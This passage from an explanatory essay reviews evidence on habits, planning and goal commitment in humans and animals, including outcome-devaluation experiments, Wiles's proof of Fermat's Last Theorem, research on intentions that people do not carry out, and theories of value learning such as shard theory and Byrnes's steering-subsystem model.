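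The averages hid a large difference between individuals. An unplanned statistical analysis divided participants into 94 who changed their behaviour after devaluation and 212 who changed it little or not at all. The proportions were similar after one day of training and after three. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task produces habits so quickly that most people have them after a day, so further training adds little. Among the 199 people who completed questionnaires, those with little anxiety and worry seemed to become more habitual with longer training. Volunteers for scanner studies tend to be less anxious, which might explain why Tricomi found an effect of longer training. But *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain (2022)* describes a repeat of the task inside a scanner, with 62 people training for three days and 61 for one, and longer training again made no difference.

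*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many of the 212 still wanted the snack. A person full of M&Ms may be happy to earn some for later, and participants don't have to eat what they win. Pressing for them would then be goal-directed. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would now reduce participants' earnings.

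Of the 107 people analysed, 71 were in the group that responded strongly to the change, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. The strong responders included 40 of the 52 people trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 trained for one day, the opposite of what we would expect if longer training formed habits. People who rated the devalued reward as more pleasant were more likely to keep pressing for it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed Pool's data.

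Incomplete devaluation is therefore part of the explanation, though probably not all of it. The correlation in Pool's data was only 0.20, which leaves most of the variation between people unexplained, even allowing for imprecise ratings. Being told that gold now loses money may also make people think about what they are doing more than being full does. The new experiment shows that people can easily override whatever they learned from three days of button-pressing, but they may still have learned a habit.

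Researchers can also test for habit by changing what an action causes rather than what its result is worth. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that this test was no more successful at revealing habits after three days of training.

### Habits under time pressure

If people form habits but override them, the habits should appear when they have no time to think. Hardwick and three colleagues (2019) tested this with 22 people. Participants learned to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. Participants learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, no more slowly than after minimal practice, so by this measure they had no habit.

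The next test controlled how long participants had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared 0 to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, they could only guess. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds they often pressed the old key, and with more time they usually pressed the new one. After minimal practice, they showed no such preference for the old key.

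Hardwick and his colleagues explain the result as a race. The old response is ready at time T₁ and the new one, which replaces it, at a later time T₂. Both times vary from trial to trial. Leaving guesses aside, the chance that someone who must act at time t presses the old key is

P(old key at t) = P(T₁ < t) × P(T₂ > t)

Suppose the old response takes an average of 400 milliseconds to prepare (T₁) and the new one takes 550 (T₂), each with a standard deviation of 100. Someone who must act at 475 milliseconds has a 77 per cent chance of having the old response ready and a 77 per cent chance of not yet having the new one, so they press the old key about 60 per cent of the time. At 800 milliseconds they press it less than 1 per cent of the time. If practice reduces the average of T₁ to 350, the highest rate of old-key presses rises to about 71 per cent, even though the person prepares the new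 response as well as before.

A second experiment gave 14 people 20,000 trials over 20 days. They were more likely to press the old key under time pressure, and the increase was about what the model predicted from their faster preparation. When they had no time limit, they also needed 76 trials to learn the new arrangement, partly because they had become used to answering quickly.

The swapped-key test provides the clearest laboratory evidence that practice gives people habits, but it concerns which movement they make, not which outcome they pursue. A driver who reaches for the gear stick with the wrong hand in a foreign car still wants to change gear. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* directly compared the test with outcome devaluation under time limits and found different results. Withholding a response that earns a devalued outcome seems to be a different problem from choosing the right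 key. A half-second slip is also a poor model for a habit such as overeating, because a person has many chances to reconsider during a meal.

### Stored values and planning

Two formulas make the contrast between model-free and model-based learners exact. The model-free learner's stored value for an action a is a single number, Q(a), which it adjusts after each reward r:

new Q(a) = Q(a) + α · (r − Q(a))

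The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. If Q is 0.5, α is 0.2 and the reward is 1, Q rises to 0.6. The model-based learner keeps no such number. Each time it chooses, it applies a version of the explicit-goal formula, in which V(s) is the learned value of reaching state s:

Q(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · V(s)

If pellets become disgusting, a model-based rat lowers V for the state of having a pellet, and the value of pressing falls with it. A model-free rat keeps its old value for pressing and lowers it only through further presses that produce the now-disgusting pellets.

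Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game in which the two learners behave differently. The player first chooses between A and B. A leads to screen 1 on 70 per cent of tries and to screen 2 on the rest, and B does the opposite. On either screen the player chooses again and may win money, and the odds of winning change slowly.

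Suppose every value starts at 0.5. A player picks A, lands on screen 2 against the odds, and wins. With α at 0.2, a model-free learner raises its value for A. A model-based learner raises its value for screen 2, which B reaches more often:

| Learner | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-free | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Model-based | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 | B |

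People's choices showed the influence of both model-free and model-based learning. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had associated with model-free learning, showed both influences in about the same proportions as the choices. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free system in the brain.

The mixture does not show how much people plan when planning improves their results. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* uses simulations to show that a model-based player of this game wins no more than a model-free one, so players have little reason to make the effort. Model-free learning is also not the same as habit. According to de Wit and colleagues, two studies found that people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, while the amount of model-free learning made no difference.

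Stored values and planning can also work together. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris (2015) found that people tend to select goals by stored value and then plan flexibly to reach them. This saves effort, because nobody can work out the consequences of every goal they might adopt. A woman who has enjoyed many evenings at a restaurant may choose it again for that reason, without comparing it with the alternatives, and then work out a new route when she finds the road closed. Habit can also start the planning, as in Kool's (2018) example of a commuter who checks the traffic reports every day before leaving work and uses them to choose a route.

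Most evidence of planning in modern life is about how people choose means, so it leaves open how they choose goals. IVF patients take many unfamiliar steps to have a child, and dieters order drugs that their ancestors never had. On Cushman and Morris's account, people could do all this for a goal they chose because similar goals had been rewarding before. They could then plan very well and still pursue a goal whose stored value is out of date. A person might also keep to a goal simply because they have chosen it, which is a separate source of inflexibility.

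### Salt-deprived rats

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) is hard to explain in terms of stored values. Rats learned to avoid a cue that predicted an intensely salty solution, which they found repulsive. The researchers then induced salt deprivation in the rats for the first time in their lives. When the cue next appeared, the rats approached it at once, before tasting the solution in their new state.

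A model-free learner would have kept avoiding the cue, because all its experience of the cue had been bad. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so they could not have learned from earlier deprivation. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains such results by supposing that the brain recalculates a cue's attraction from what the cue predicts and what the body currently needs. The idea builds on a suggestion, which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits to the psychologist Frederick Toates, that hunger makes learned signals for food more attractive, just as it makes food taste better.

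The rats changed their behaviour as quickly as a planner would, but an inherited rule such as "when short of salt, approach whatever goes with salt" could produce the same change without planning, provided that the rat has learned what goes with salt. In the heuristic-bundle formula, salt deprivation changes the weight wᵢ(s) of a rule the rat already had. An immediate response to a change in value is therefore not enough to show planning. The experimenter also has to show that the animal is acting on knowledge of what its action will cause.

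The rats' flexibility also has an evolutionary explanation. These rats had never been deprived of salt before, but their ancestors had, so selection could have prepared them for it. This explanation does not extend to things that are new to the whole species, such as diet cola or the contraceptive pill for humans.

Cues can also make people less flexible. De Wit and colleagues describe experiments in which participants could press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms. A picture they had learned to associate with popcorn made them favour the popcorn key, even after researchers had devalued the popcorn. Without the picture, they chose according to what they currently wanted. If food advertisements work similarly, they could prompt people to seek snacks they would otherwise not want.

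### Addiction as choice

In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Hogarth (2020) reviews the evidence and argues that addiction is driven more by goal-directed choice than by habit, although it looks like the strongest everyday case for habit because people keep taking drugs that are ruining their lives. He compares three theories: that addicted people value the drug too highly, that cues trigger drug use as a habit, and that drug use is a compulsion that no longer responds to harmful consequences.

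Hogarth finds most support for the view that addicted people place excessive value on the drug. More dependent people choose the drug over alternatives more often and will give up more to get it. Their choices follow the drug's expected value, and stress, low mood and withdrawal all increase how often they choose it. These effects are larger in people with psychiatric symptoms and in those who use the drug to cope. Habits appear in drug-exposed animals, but often disappear when the animal faces a more complex decision or when responding still brings a reward. Addicted people usually face both conditions, since they have to find money and a dealer, and the drug is still rewarding.

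Some studies find that addicted people adjust less well to devaluation than others do. Strong habits could explain this, as the habit theory proposes, but so could weak planning. De Wit and colleagues point out that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who did badly on one version of the devaluation test tended to know less about which action produced which outcome, as one would expect if their planning was weak.

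Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues argue in *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (2024) that a concept of compulsion taken mainly from animal experiments does not fit what clinicians see in patients. They repeat this criticism in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (2025). Ersche replies in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* (2024) that such critics stress the differences between addicted and obsessive-compulsive patients and leave out the similarities. She adds that the critics do not deny that addicted people have habits.

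The two sides may partly be describing different actions. A smoker can light a cigarette without noticing and still plan a trip to get more, as the Efe smokers did when they walked long distances for tobacco. Hogarth's argument is strongest for getting the drug, which takes planning whenever the usual supply fails. On his account, a person can plan how to get relief from misery and also overestimate what that relief is worth.

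### From the laboratory to new environments

These experiments test flexibility on a small scale. In outcome devaluation, researchers reduce the value of a familiar reward and check whether people stop the familiar action that earns it. Passing such a test doesn't show that someone can plan a month ahead or find a means they have never used, as couples do when they turn to IVF.

The goals are also artificial. *GOALIATH* points out that most laboratory studies ask for meaningless responses to meaningless stimuli, so participants pursue goals that none of their drives or needs support. Keeping such a goal in mind may take unusual effort, which could make human self-control look more effortful than it is. The snack experiments involve a real drive, but the amounts are small and participants know the study will end in a few days.

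In other respects the laboratory probably makes people look more flexible than they are, because participants have few distractions and the experimenter has just drawn their attention to the change in value. In daily life, according to Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), settings, times of day and preceding actions can trigger a habit directly, without an active goal. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat more of it there, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit did not affect how much they ate.

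Running the experiment in people's ordinary surroundings can reduce these problems. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game that participants played on their phones. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, which laboratory studies had mostly failed to show. But the most engaged players, who had more practice and won more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. This is only a correlation, and engaged players may differ from the rest in other ways, but it still counts against the idea that repetition alone turns an action into a habit.

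## Persistence with deliberately chosen goals

Experiments on habit last minutes or days, and participants already know every action they will need. Outside the laboratory, people adopt goals that no ancestor could have had, such as proving a theorem, and spend years looking for methods that nobody has found yet. These projects are the strongest human evidence for the explicit-goal model, because rules for familiar situations don't include the steps they require.

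People also hold on to such aims more firmly than a pure planner would. *Goal commitment* is the tendency to stay with a goal because one has chosen it, even when a better option appears. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes people as flexible about how they reach a goal but rigid about the goal itself. A cook who has settled on lasagne but finds no pasta sheets at the shop may drive to another shop without considering a different dish. The explicit-goal formula doesn't predict this, because it compares every possible outcome at each choice.

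### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The British mathematician Andrew Wiles spent eight years on a proof of Pierre de Fermat's claim, made around 1637, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles read about the problem in a library book when he was ten and tried to solve it as a teenager. As a graduate student he put it aside because nobody had a promising approach, and studied elliptic curves, which are defined by a type of cubic equation.

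In 1986 Kenneth Ribet completed an argument showing that if Fermat was wrong, there would be an elliptic curve that violated the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. The conjecture says that every elliptic curve corresponds to a highly symmetrical function called a modular form. Anyone who proved it for a large enough class of curves would therefore prove Fermat right. When Wiles heard the news, he dropped his unrelated research and began work at home in Princeton, telling almost nobody. In the explicit-goal model's terms, he had wanted the outcome since childhood (U), and Ribet's result raised his estimate of the chance of reaching it (P).

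Simon Singh's history *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997) describes how often Wiles changed his plan. He needed a way to show that the curves and the modular forms matched, and first tried to adapt Iwasawa theory, which he knew from his student days. By 1991 he was stuck. His former supervisor told him about a new method by Matthias Flach, who had built on work by Victor Kolyvagin. Wiles switched to it and spent many months extending it. In May 1993 his proof did not yet cover one family of curves, but a remark in a paper by Barry Mazur suggested a way to handle them. Wiles announced the proof that June.

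The referees then found that the extended Kolyvagin–Flach method did not do everything the argument required. Wiles tried to repair the proof, joined in January 1994 by his former student Richard Taylor, and by the end of that summer he was close to giving up. In September, while working out exactly why the method failed, he saw that the same reason would make his abandoned Iwasawa approach work. The proof appeared in 1995.

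Neither Wiles nor his ancestors had ever met these obstacles. Each time, he changed his method but kept the same goal. He may well have used general rules, such as "look for ideas in recent papers", but only someone who represents the goal can tell whether an idea would help achieve it.

Wiles also depended on other people and institutions. Princeton paid him while he published little. Earlier mathematicians had supplied the conjecture and its link to Fermat, and the referees caught an error he had missed. Larger projects rely on institutions even more. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak. In 1962 its managers changed the whole flight plan, choosing to send a small lander down from lunar orbit, but they kept the goal of a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Budgets, contracts and a president's public promise kept the programme committed to that goal. An engineer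 who designed a valve could have been working for the salary, so an institution's persistence is poor evidence about what its members want.

Wiles is famous because he solved a problem that many others had tried and failed to solve over more than three centuries. His case shows that a person can keep a goal for years while changing the means of pursuing it, but it doesn't show how often people do so.

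### Commitment before any investment

Experiments can measure commitment to a goal by comparing people with a computer planner that doesn't commit to one. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked 50 students to steer a hungry character across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that random drift would sometimes push the character off course. On the last trial, the researchers timed the drift to occur as soon as a student moved toward one restaurant and away from the other. It pushed the character a step the opposite way, leaving the chosen restaurant two steps farther away than the other. Thirty-five of the 50 students still went to the restaurant they had first chosen. A computer model that always looked for the shortest remaining route did so in none of 50 runs.

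Two extra steps is a short distance, and longer distances did affect people's choices. In another of the experiments, 20 students collected dots, with two on the screen at any time. When one dot was five steps further away than the other, they chose it 17 per cent of the time if it was left over from the previous round, but only 4 per cent of the time if it had just appeared. Already having the distant dot in mind made students more likely to choose it, but they still usually chose the nearer one.

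Cheng and colleagues also found that people give up options they could have kept without taking a longer path. At some crossroads, one path led to a single restaurant and an equally short path kept both within reach. Online participants took the path to a single restaurant 64 per cent of the time when they came to the crossroads after four steps, but only 34 per cent of the time when they faced it at the start. People seem to keep both options until they have decided on one, and then give up the other. On similar maps where both paths kept both restaurants within reach, these preferences disappeared.

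The usual explanation for such stubbornness is sunk cost, the idea that people stay with a project because of the time or money they have already spent on it. Chu and Schulz (2022) removed that possibility in *Because I want to*. Participants read about two groups of animals in equal trouble, such as hungry kittens and lost kittens, and chose which to help. Helping one group always took more work, for example 20 clicks instead of 5. Some participants saw the work involved before they chose. Others chose first, then learned that their choice was the harder one and that they could switch. The table shows how often, out of four stories, participants ended up with the harder task.

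| Participants | Saw the work before choosing | Saw the work after choosing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 adults | 1.14 | 2.89 |
| 42 children aged 4 to 6 | 1.14 | 2.81 |

Participants had invested nothing when they were offered the chance to switch, and the comparison was easy enough for a four-year-old. In a further experiment with 41 adults, the researchers sometimes announced that the chosen animals had already received help. Participants then kept the harder task in an average of 0.85 out of two stories, down from 1.41. Commitment therefore weakens when the goal no longer serves a purpose, as a goal-directed action should in an outcome-devaluation test. However, a purely goal-directed person would have had no reason to keep the harder task in any of the stories.

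Chu and Schulz suggest that a goal is rewarding as soon as people adopt it, because it determines what to think about and do next. They call the work preliminary. People may also have persisted because they felt they had promised to rescue the kittens. The restaurant game is less open to that objection, since nobody in it needed rescuing.

### Why a steady goal can be useful

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that commitment looks irrational mainly because experiments leave out its benefits. They give three reasons why stable goals could help people.

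One reason to keep a chosen goal is that deliberation takes effort. Someone who keeps a goal can save that effort for planning the means, as Cushman and Morris found people tend to do. A fixed goal also lets other people plan around it. For example, a cook can sensibly ask a housemate to buy pasta for lasagne only if lasagne will still be the plan that evening.

Another is protection from temptation. People tend to discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward of size A after a delay D feels worth

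value = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose a home-cooked dinner is worth 10, a takeaway is worth 6 and is ready an hour sooner, and k is 1 per hour. Nine hours before the takeaway would be ready, it is worth 6/10 = 0.6 and the dinner 10/11 = 0.91. Outside the takeaway that evening, it is worth 6 and the dinner 10/2 = 5. The preference has reversed although the person has learned nothing new. Someone who doesn't reopen the question eats the better dinner.

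Attention may help people stick with a goal once they have chosen it. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had 30 people play a game in which they filled nets with octopus, crab or fish. Each round offered a different quantity of each, and the quantities drifted from round to round and sometimes jumped. A net could hold only one kind, switching kinds emptied it, and only a full net earned a reward. Compared with a model that simulated future offers and picked the fastest way to fill a net, people stayed with their current catch too long, and this bias grew as the net filled. They also became less sensitive to good offers of the other kinds, but still noticed when their own kind became scarce.

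In a separate memory task, the same people located a briefly flashed picture faster and more accurately when it showed what they were currently collecting. People with a larger accuracy advantage tended to be more reluctant to switch in the fishing game (a correlation of 0.50). This suggests that they persisted partly because they paid less attention to the alternatives.

In brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked progress toward a full net even between decisions. The researchers then tested 23 patients with brain damage, and the five with damage in this region over-committed less and filled their nets faster than the others. In Science News' *This new year, maybe resolve to quit*, Holton says such people can still struggle in daily life, for instance to hold down a job. Five patients are too few to establish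 that they struggle because they commit less, but the contrast fits the idea that commitment lowers scores in a short game and helps over years.

The last reason is that a concrete goal can motivate people when the value behind it is too abstract to guide action. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly take an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may join a football match for exercise and company, but during play they want to score, and that desire guides where they run. Holton and colleagues also mention Saint Simeon Stylites, who lived on a pillar in the desert for 36 years for the sake of spiritual purity. People may keep pursuing a concrete goal after it stops serving its purpose, as when a badly injured player insists on finishing the match. This reason is a proposal that the grid and fishing games don't test.

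### Over-commitment as a heuristic

If commitment saves effort, it may itself be a local rule. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) tested this in four experiments with 199 people. In the main version, players collected sets of seven cat, hat or car tokens and earned points only for complete sets. In some blocks of 30 rounds, one kind of token turned up on 80 per cent of tries and the other two on 20 per cent. The easiest kind changed with each new block. Players kept the tokens from unfinished sets, so they lost nothing by switching.

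Players too often chose the set that was most nearly complete instead of the one they could finish soonest. Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this by "momentum", a quantity that they define by analogy with physics:

momentum = share of the goal completed × current rate of progress

Here is an invented case in which momentum and planning disagree:

| Set | Tokens held | Chance of a token per round | Expected rounds to finish | Momentum |
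| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 5 of 7 | 0.2 | 2 / 0.2 = 10 | 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Hat | 1 of 7 | 0.8 | 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 | 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.11 |

A player who plans to finish a set soon collects hats, while one who follows momentum collects cats. Players also have to learn from experience how quickly each set grows, so a set that grew quickly in the last block remains somewhat attractive after the odds change.

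A model based on momentum predicted people's choices better than models that planned ahead, including some that planned badly. When the researchers told players the odds in each block, but not which token was the easy one, players relied less on past progress but still too much. In simulations, momentum earned almost as much as planning when the odds drifted gradually, but fell behind when the odds reversed suddenly. Momentum works while the near future resembles the recent past, much as sweetness is a useful guide to energy while the food supply stays the same.

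Research on interrupted tasks also suggests that people may follow a simple rule. In a typical study, an experimenter stops people partway through a puzzle and later leaves them free to do as they like. Ghibellini and Meier, in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined 21 publications and found that people resumed the task about 67 per cent of the time. They compare this with a chance rate of 50 per cent, which is arbitrary because there is no reason to expect a bored person to be equally likely to pick up a puzzle or leave it. Across 38 publications, people recalled finished and unfinished tasks about equally often, contrary to the better-known claim that they remember unfinished tasks more easily.

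Two of the reviewed studies suggest different explanations for why people resume interrupted tasks. In one, some patients with severe amnesia went back to a puzzle that they could not remember starting. Seeing the half-finished puzzle may have been enough to prompt them, although they also had twenty minutes to fill. In the other, people resumed less often if they knew in advance that they would be paid for taking part. Their goal may have been the payment rather than the finished puzzle, in which case they would have achieved it as soon as the session ended.

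There is therefore good evidence that people use a rule of thumb to decide whether to continue. But a player who follows momentum still needs a goal, because they have to know what a full set is and how much of it is missing. Two different cards could yield each kind of token, and the cards and their positions changed from round to round, so players could not collect a set by repeating one movement. In these games, the heuristic helps players select a goal, and they use their knowledge of which actions serve that goal to decide what to do.

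### Intentions that people don't carry out

People sometimes over-commit to goals, but they also abandon goals they sincerely hold. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses, which covered 422 studies, and found that the strength of people's intentions explained 28 per cent of the variation in what they later did. Ryan Rhodes and Gert-Jan de Bruijn (2013) looked at ten studies of exercise, with 3,899 people in total, and found that 46 per cent of those who intended to be active did not follow through.

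Such correlations may even overstate the influence of intentions, since people who already exercise tend to intend to keep exercising. Experiments avoid this problem by changing intentions and then measuring behaviour. Thomas Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 such experiments. On average, the interventions strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. At 0.36, the average person in the treated group did more of the behaviour than about 64 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

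Some of this failure is compatible with planning, because people fall ill, lose their jobs or find a better use for their time. Much of it looks more like what happens to dieters, who keep the same goal but give in to appetite or circumstances on a given day. A goal such as "exercise more" also doesn't specify when to act, so on any particular evening people have to choose between exercising and whatever else they could do.

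If-then plans are a remedy for this. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people decide in advance when and where to act, in the form "if it is Monday and I have finished work, then I will go to the pool". The person deliberately sets up a local rule, and the cue then starts the action. In the heuristic-bundle model, they add a rule hᵢ to the bundle because they expect it to serve a goal that the rule does not mention.

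Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) found that planning when, where and how to act improved goal attainment by an average of 0.65 standard deviations across 94 tests. A later meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Effects in the field can be smaller. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent employees of an American company reminders about free flu vaccinations. About 33 per cent of those who received only the clinic details came for a vaccination, and a prompt to write down a date and time raised this by about 4 percentage points.

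This evidence limits how far Wiles's case generalizes to other people. His problem had fascinated him since childhood and his job gave him time to work on it, whereas someone who intends to exercise may have neither advantage.

### Status and the choice of goal

Evolved drives may still motivate people to pursue goals that no ancestor had. The drive for status is the obvious candidate, because people admire those who solve famous problems. Cheng and colleagues mention a follow-up study in which participants kept to their first destination more often when somebody was watching. *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, proposes that people who commit to a goal when alone are presenting themselves to an imagined audience. If so, even solitary persistence could come from a drive to look reliable.

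Some of what Wiles did suggests that he wanted credit. He worked in secret, and after the referees found the gap he withheld the manuscript, which another mathematician might have used to finish the proof. But secrecy also helped him concentrate, and as a Princeton professor he had quicker and safer ways to win admiration than working on a problem that might have taken the rest of his life. A desire for status might explain why he wanted to do something remarkable, but not why he chose this theorem.

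Wiles also could not have chosen between Iwasawa theory and the Kolyvagin–Flach method on the basis of a desire for admiration alone. He needed a standard for a valid proof, just as Sidgwick's footballers need to know where the goal is. The status reading is therefore compatible with the explicit-goal model, because it concerns where the value in U comes from, while the model describes what people do once an outcome has that value.

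People in these cases pursue an outcome they have adopted, such as a proof or a full net, rather than fitness. Drives such as the desire for status probably influence which outcomes they adopt and how hard they try, but experiments have not yet separated the wish to reach a goal from the wish to be seen reaching it. IVF patients' aim may come directly from an evolved drive, whereas a proof is at most an indirect way to satisfy one.

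People find means largely by planning, but they decide whether to keep a goal partly by simpler rules, which favour whatever they have already chosen or nearly finished. The planning is the best evidence that people represent goals at all, since they can replace a failed method with one that nobody has tried. Planning and the simpler rules can be hard to tell apart, as in Wiles's last month of work. Taylor had persuaded him to continue until the end of September, which may have reflected a sound estimate of their chances or simple reluctance to stop.

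## What the five cases share and where they differ

Each of the five bodies of evidence depends on a different separation between things that used to go together.

| Case | What came apart | What people kept pursuing | How flexible the means were | Which model gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contraception and birth rates | Sex from conception, and bringing up a child from passing on genes | Sex, children to bring up, and a good position for themselves and those children | Very flexible, from the pill to IVF | Explicit-goal for planning a family, heuristic-bundle for sexual desire |
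| Exaggerated stimuli | The look of an object from the object itself | The look, at least for the moment | Fixed in beetles, flexible in people who seek or avoid the stimulus | Heuristic-bundle for the attraction |
| Industrial food | Taste and texture from energy | Certain tastes and combinations of nutrients, often against an aim about weight | Fixed in how much they ate at a meal, flexible between meals | Heuristic-bundle for the meal, explicit-goal for shopping and dieting |
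| Laboratory tests of habit | A trained action from a worthwhile result | Often the reward's current value, though many kept responding for a snack they were full of | Flexible, except when they had only about half a second | Explicit-goal, with habitual slips |
| Deliberately chosen goals | A chosen goal from the best available option | The chosen goal | Very flexible | Explicit-goal for finding means, heuristic-bundle for deciding whether to continue |

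In the first three cases, cues largely determine what people find rewarding, and people often plan how to get it. The other two cases fit this pattern less well. Humans did not evolve a specific liking for proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. People also don't always plan how they get a reward, since Hall's participants overate without planning to.

How long a behaviour takes may predict its mechanism better than whether it concerns ends or means. Most of the behaviour that fits the heuristic-bundle model takes seconds or minutes, whereas the planning takes days or years. But more time does little to change what people like, as long-time drinkers of diet cola show.

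These rewards can also change with the state of the body. Appetite rises after weight loss, and salt-deprived rats approached a cue they had always avoided. Knowing what a cue now delivers seems to have much less effect on how attractive it is.

### Values learned from simple rewards

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, explains the mixture as a product of learning. They propose that genes build a few crude reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar when a person is hungry, and that more specific values come from experience. In their example, a baby happens to sip from a juice pouch, and the reward strengthens whatever brain activity led to the sip. At first she learns only to reach for a pouch she can see. Once she can keep track of things out of sight, she learns to turn round for a pouch behind her, and eventually she makes plans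 to get juice. Pope and Turner call the set of influences that grew from these rewards a "shard". It affects her decisions most in situations like those in which it formed.

The baby ends up wanting juice rather than the reward signal because the brain activity that the reward strengthened was about juice. The theory also explains why a dieter might avoid the sweets aisle. The desire for sweets is weak at home and strong in front of the shelf, so other shards can steer the dieter away from the aisle before the desire becomes strong.

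Pope and Turner think that genes can do little more than supply crude rewards. The brain stores learned concepts, such as death or debt, in places that genes cannot specify in advance, so genes cannot directly attach feelings to them.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that this makes the mind too much of a blank slate, because many values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation among people in a population that is due to genetic differences. A simple estimate compares identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half as much of the genes that vary between people:

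heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

In an invented example, if political views correlate at 0.45 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, their estimated heritability is 0.40. Miller gives a figure of about 40 per cent for political values and lists moral, religious and economic values that are also heritable. He adds that the home people grow up in often has surprisingly little effect.

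Heritability does not show that genes specify the content of a value. A 2012 twin study that Miller co-wrote found mobile phone use to be heritable. No gene can have evolved for texting, so genes must affect phone use through something more general, such as how much a person enjoys company.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes a similar reply in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. People inherit different innate rewards, and learning from different rewards leads them to different values. Parents have little lasting influence because they cannot see a child's thoughts and might praise the child only a few times a day, while a child who enjoys defiance may get that reward thousands of times. After leaving home, people try other ways of living and settle into those that suit them.

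Miller also points out that some heritable values appear only in adolescence or later. A commenter on his essay *The heritability of human values* replies that innate rewards change as people develop, as when the sex drive increases at puberty.

These replies defend the claim that people learn their values, but they don't show that the innate rewards are few or crude. Pope and Turner admit they don't yet understand how embarrassment over a text message comes to feel like a punishment. The salt-deprived rats are also a problem for any theory that explains values entirely by past reward. Childless couples who want a baby have never had the reward of raising one, although they may have enjoyed looking after other people's children or learned the wish from their culture.

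### An innate steering system

Byrnes's own theory gives genes a larger part. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up over 90 per cent of the brain's volume, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts with almost no useful content and builds up knowledge and skills. The steering subsystem contains innate circuits that supply the rewards guiding this learning and can also produce behaviour directly. Mice, for example, flee from a dark shape expanding overhead without having learned to do so.

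Byrnes counts social drives such as compassion as innate, so his list of innate drives is longer than shard theory's. His theory also explains the rats' behavior better, because their steering subsystem could respond to a lack of salt by changing how rewarding the cue was.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises this theory as a remarkable synthesis, and new maps of the brain's cells offer it some support. Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that most of a mouse's neurons are in regions such as the cortex and cerebellum, but the greatest variety of neuron types is in deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. They suggest that evolution enlarged the learning regions by copying similar units, while each innate drive or reflex needed its own specialised cells. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of these cells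 can produce thirst, itch or nausea.

Chen and Macosko use the division to explain mismatch. When a drive no longer suits the environment, the learning subsystem becomes good at pursuing the wrong thing. The first three rows of the table show a similar pattern, in which innate rewards stay much the same while people become more skilled at obtaining them.

The cell maps are weaker evidence about the cortex. Genes could connect the same types of cell in different ways, so a small number of types does not prove that the cortex starts without innate content. Byrnes's theory explains Wiles less easily than diet cola. A hypothalamus contains no concept of a proof, so the theory has to explain how progress on one becomes rewarding. Curiosity and a desire for admiration are plausible sources, but Byrnes considers how the social drives work to be an unsolved problem.

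### Flexibility from specialised mechanisms

Shard theory and Byrnes's theory both rely on general learning to explain flexibility. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, argue that much of this flexibility comes from many specialised mechanisms. They distinguish "dedicated intelligence", the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, from "improvisational intelligence", the ability to improvise solutions to new problems.

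Dedicated intelligence can look like planning. Male mice often kill unrelated pups, which makes the mother ready to breed again sooner. They spare their own because a male's first mating starts a timer in his nervous system that counts the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing pups shortly before his could be born. The mouse needs no concept of fatherhood for this, but an observer who saw only that he spared his own young might credit him with a goal he does not represent.

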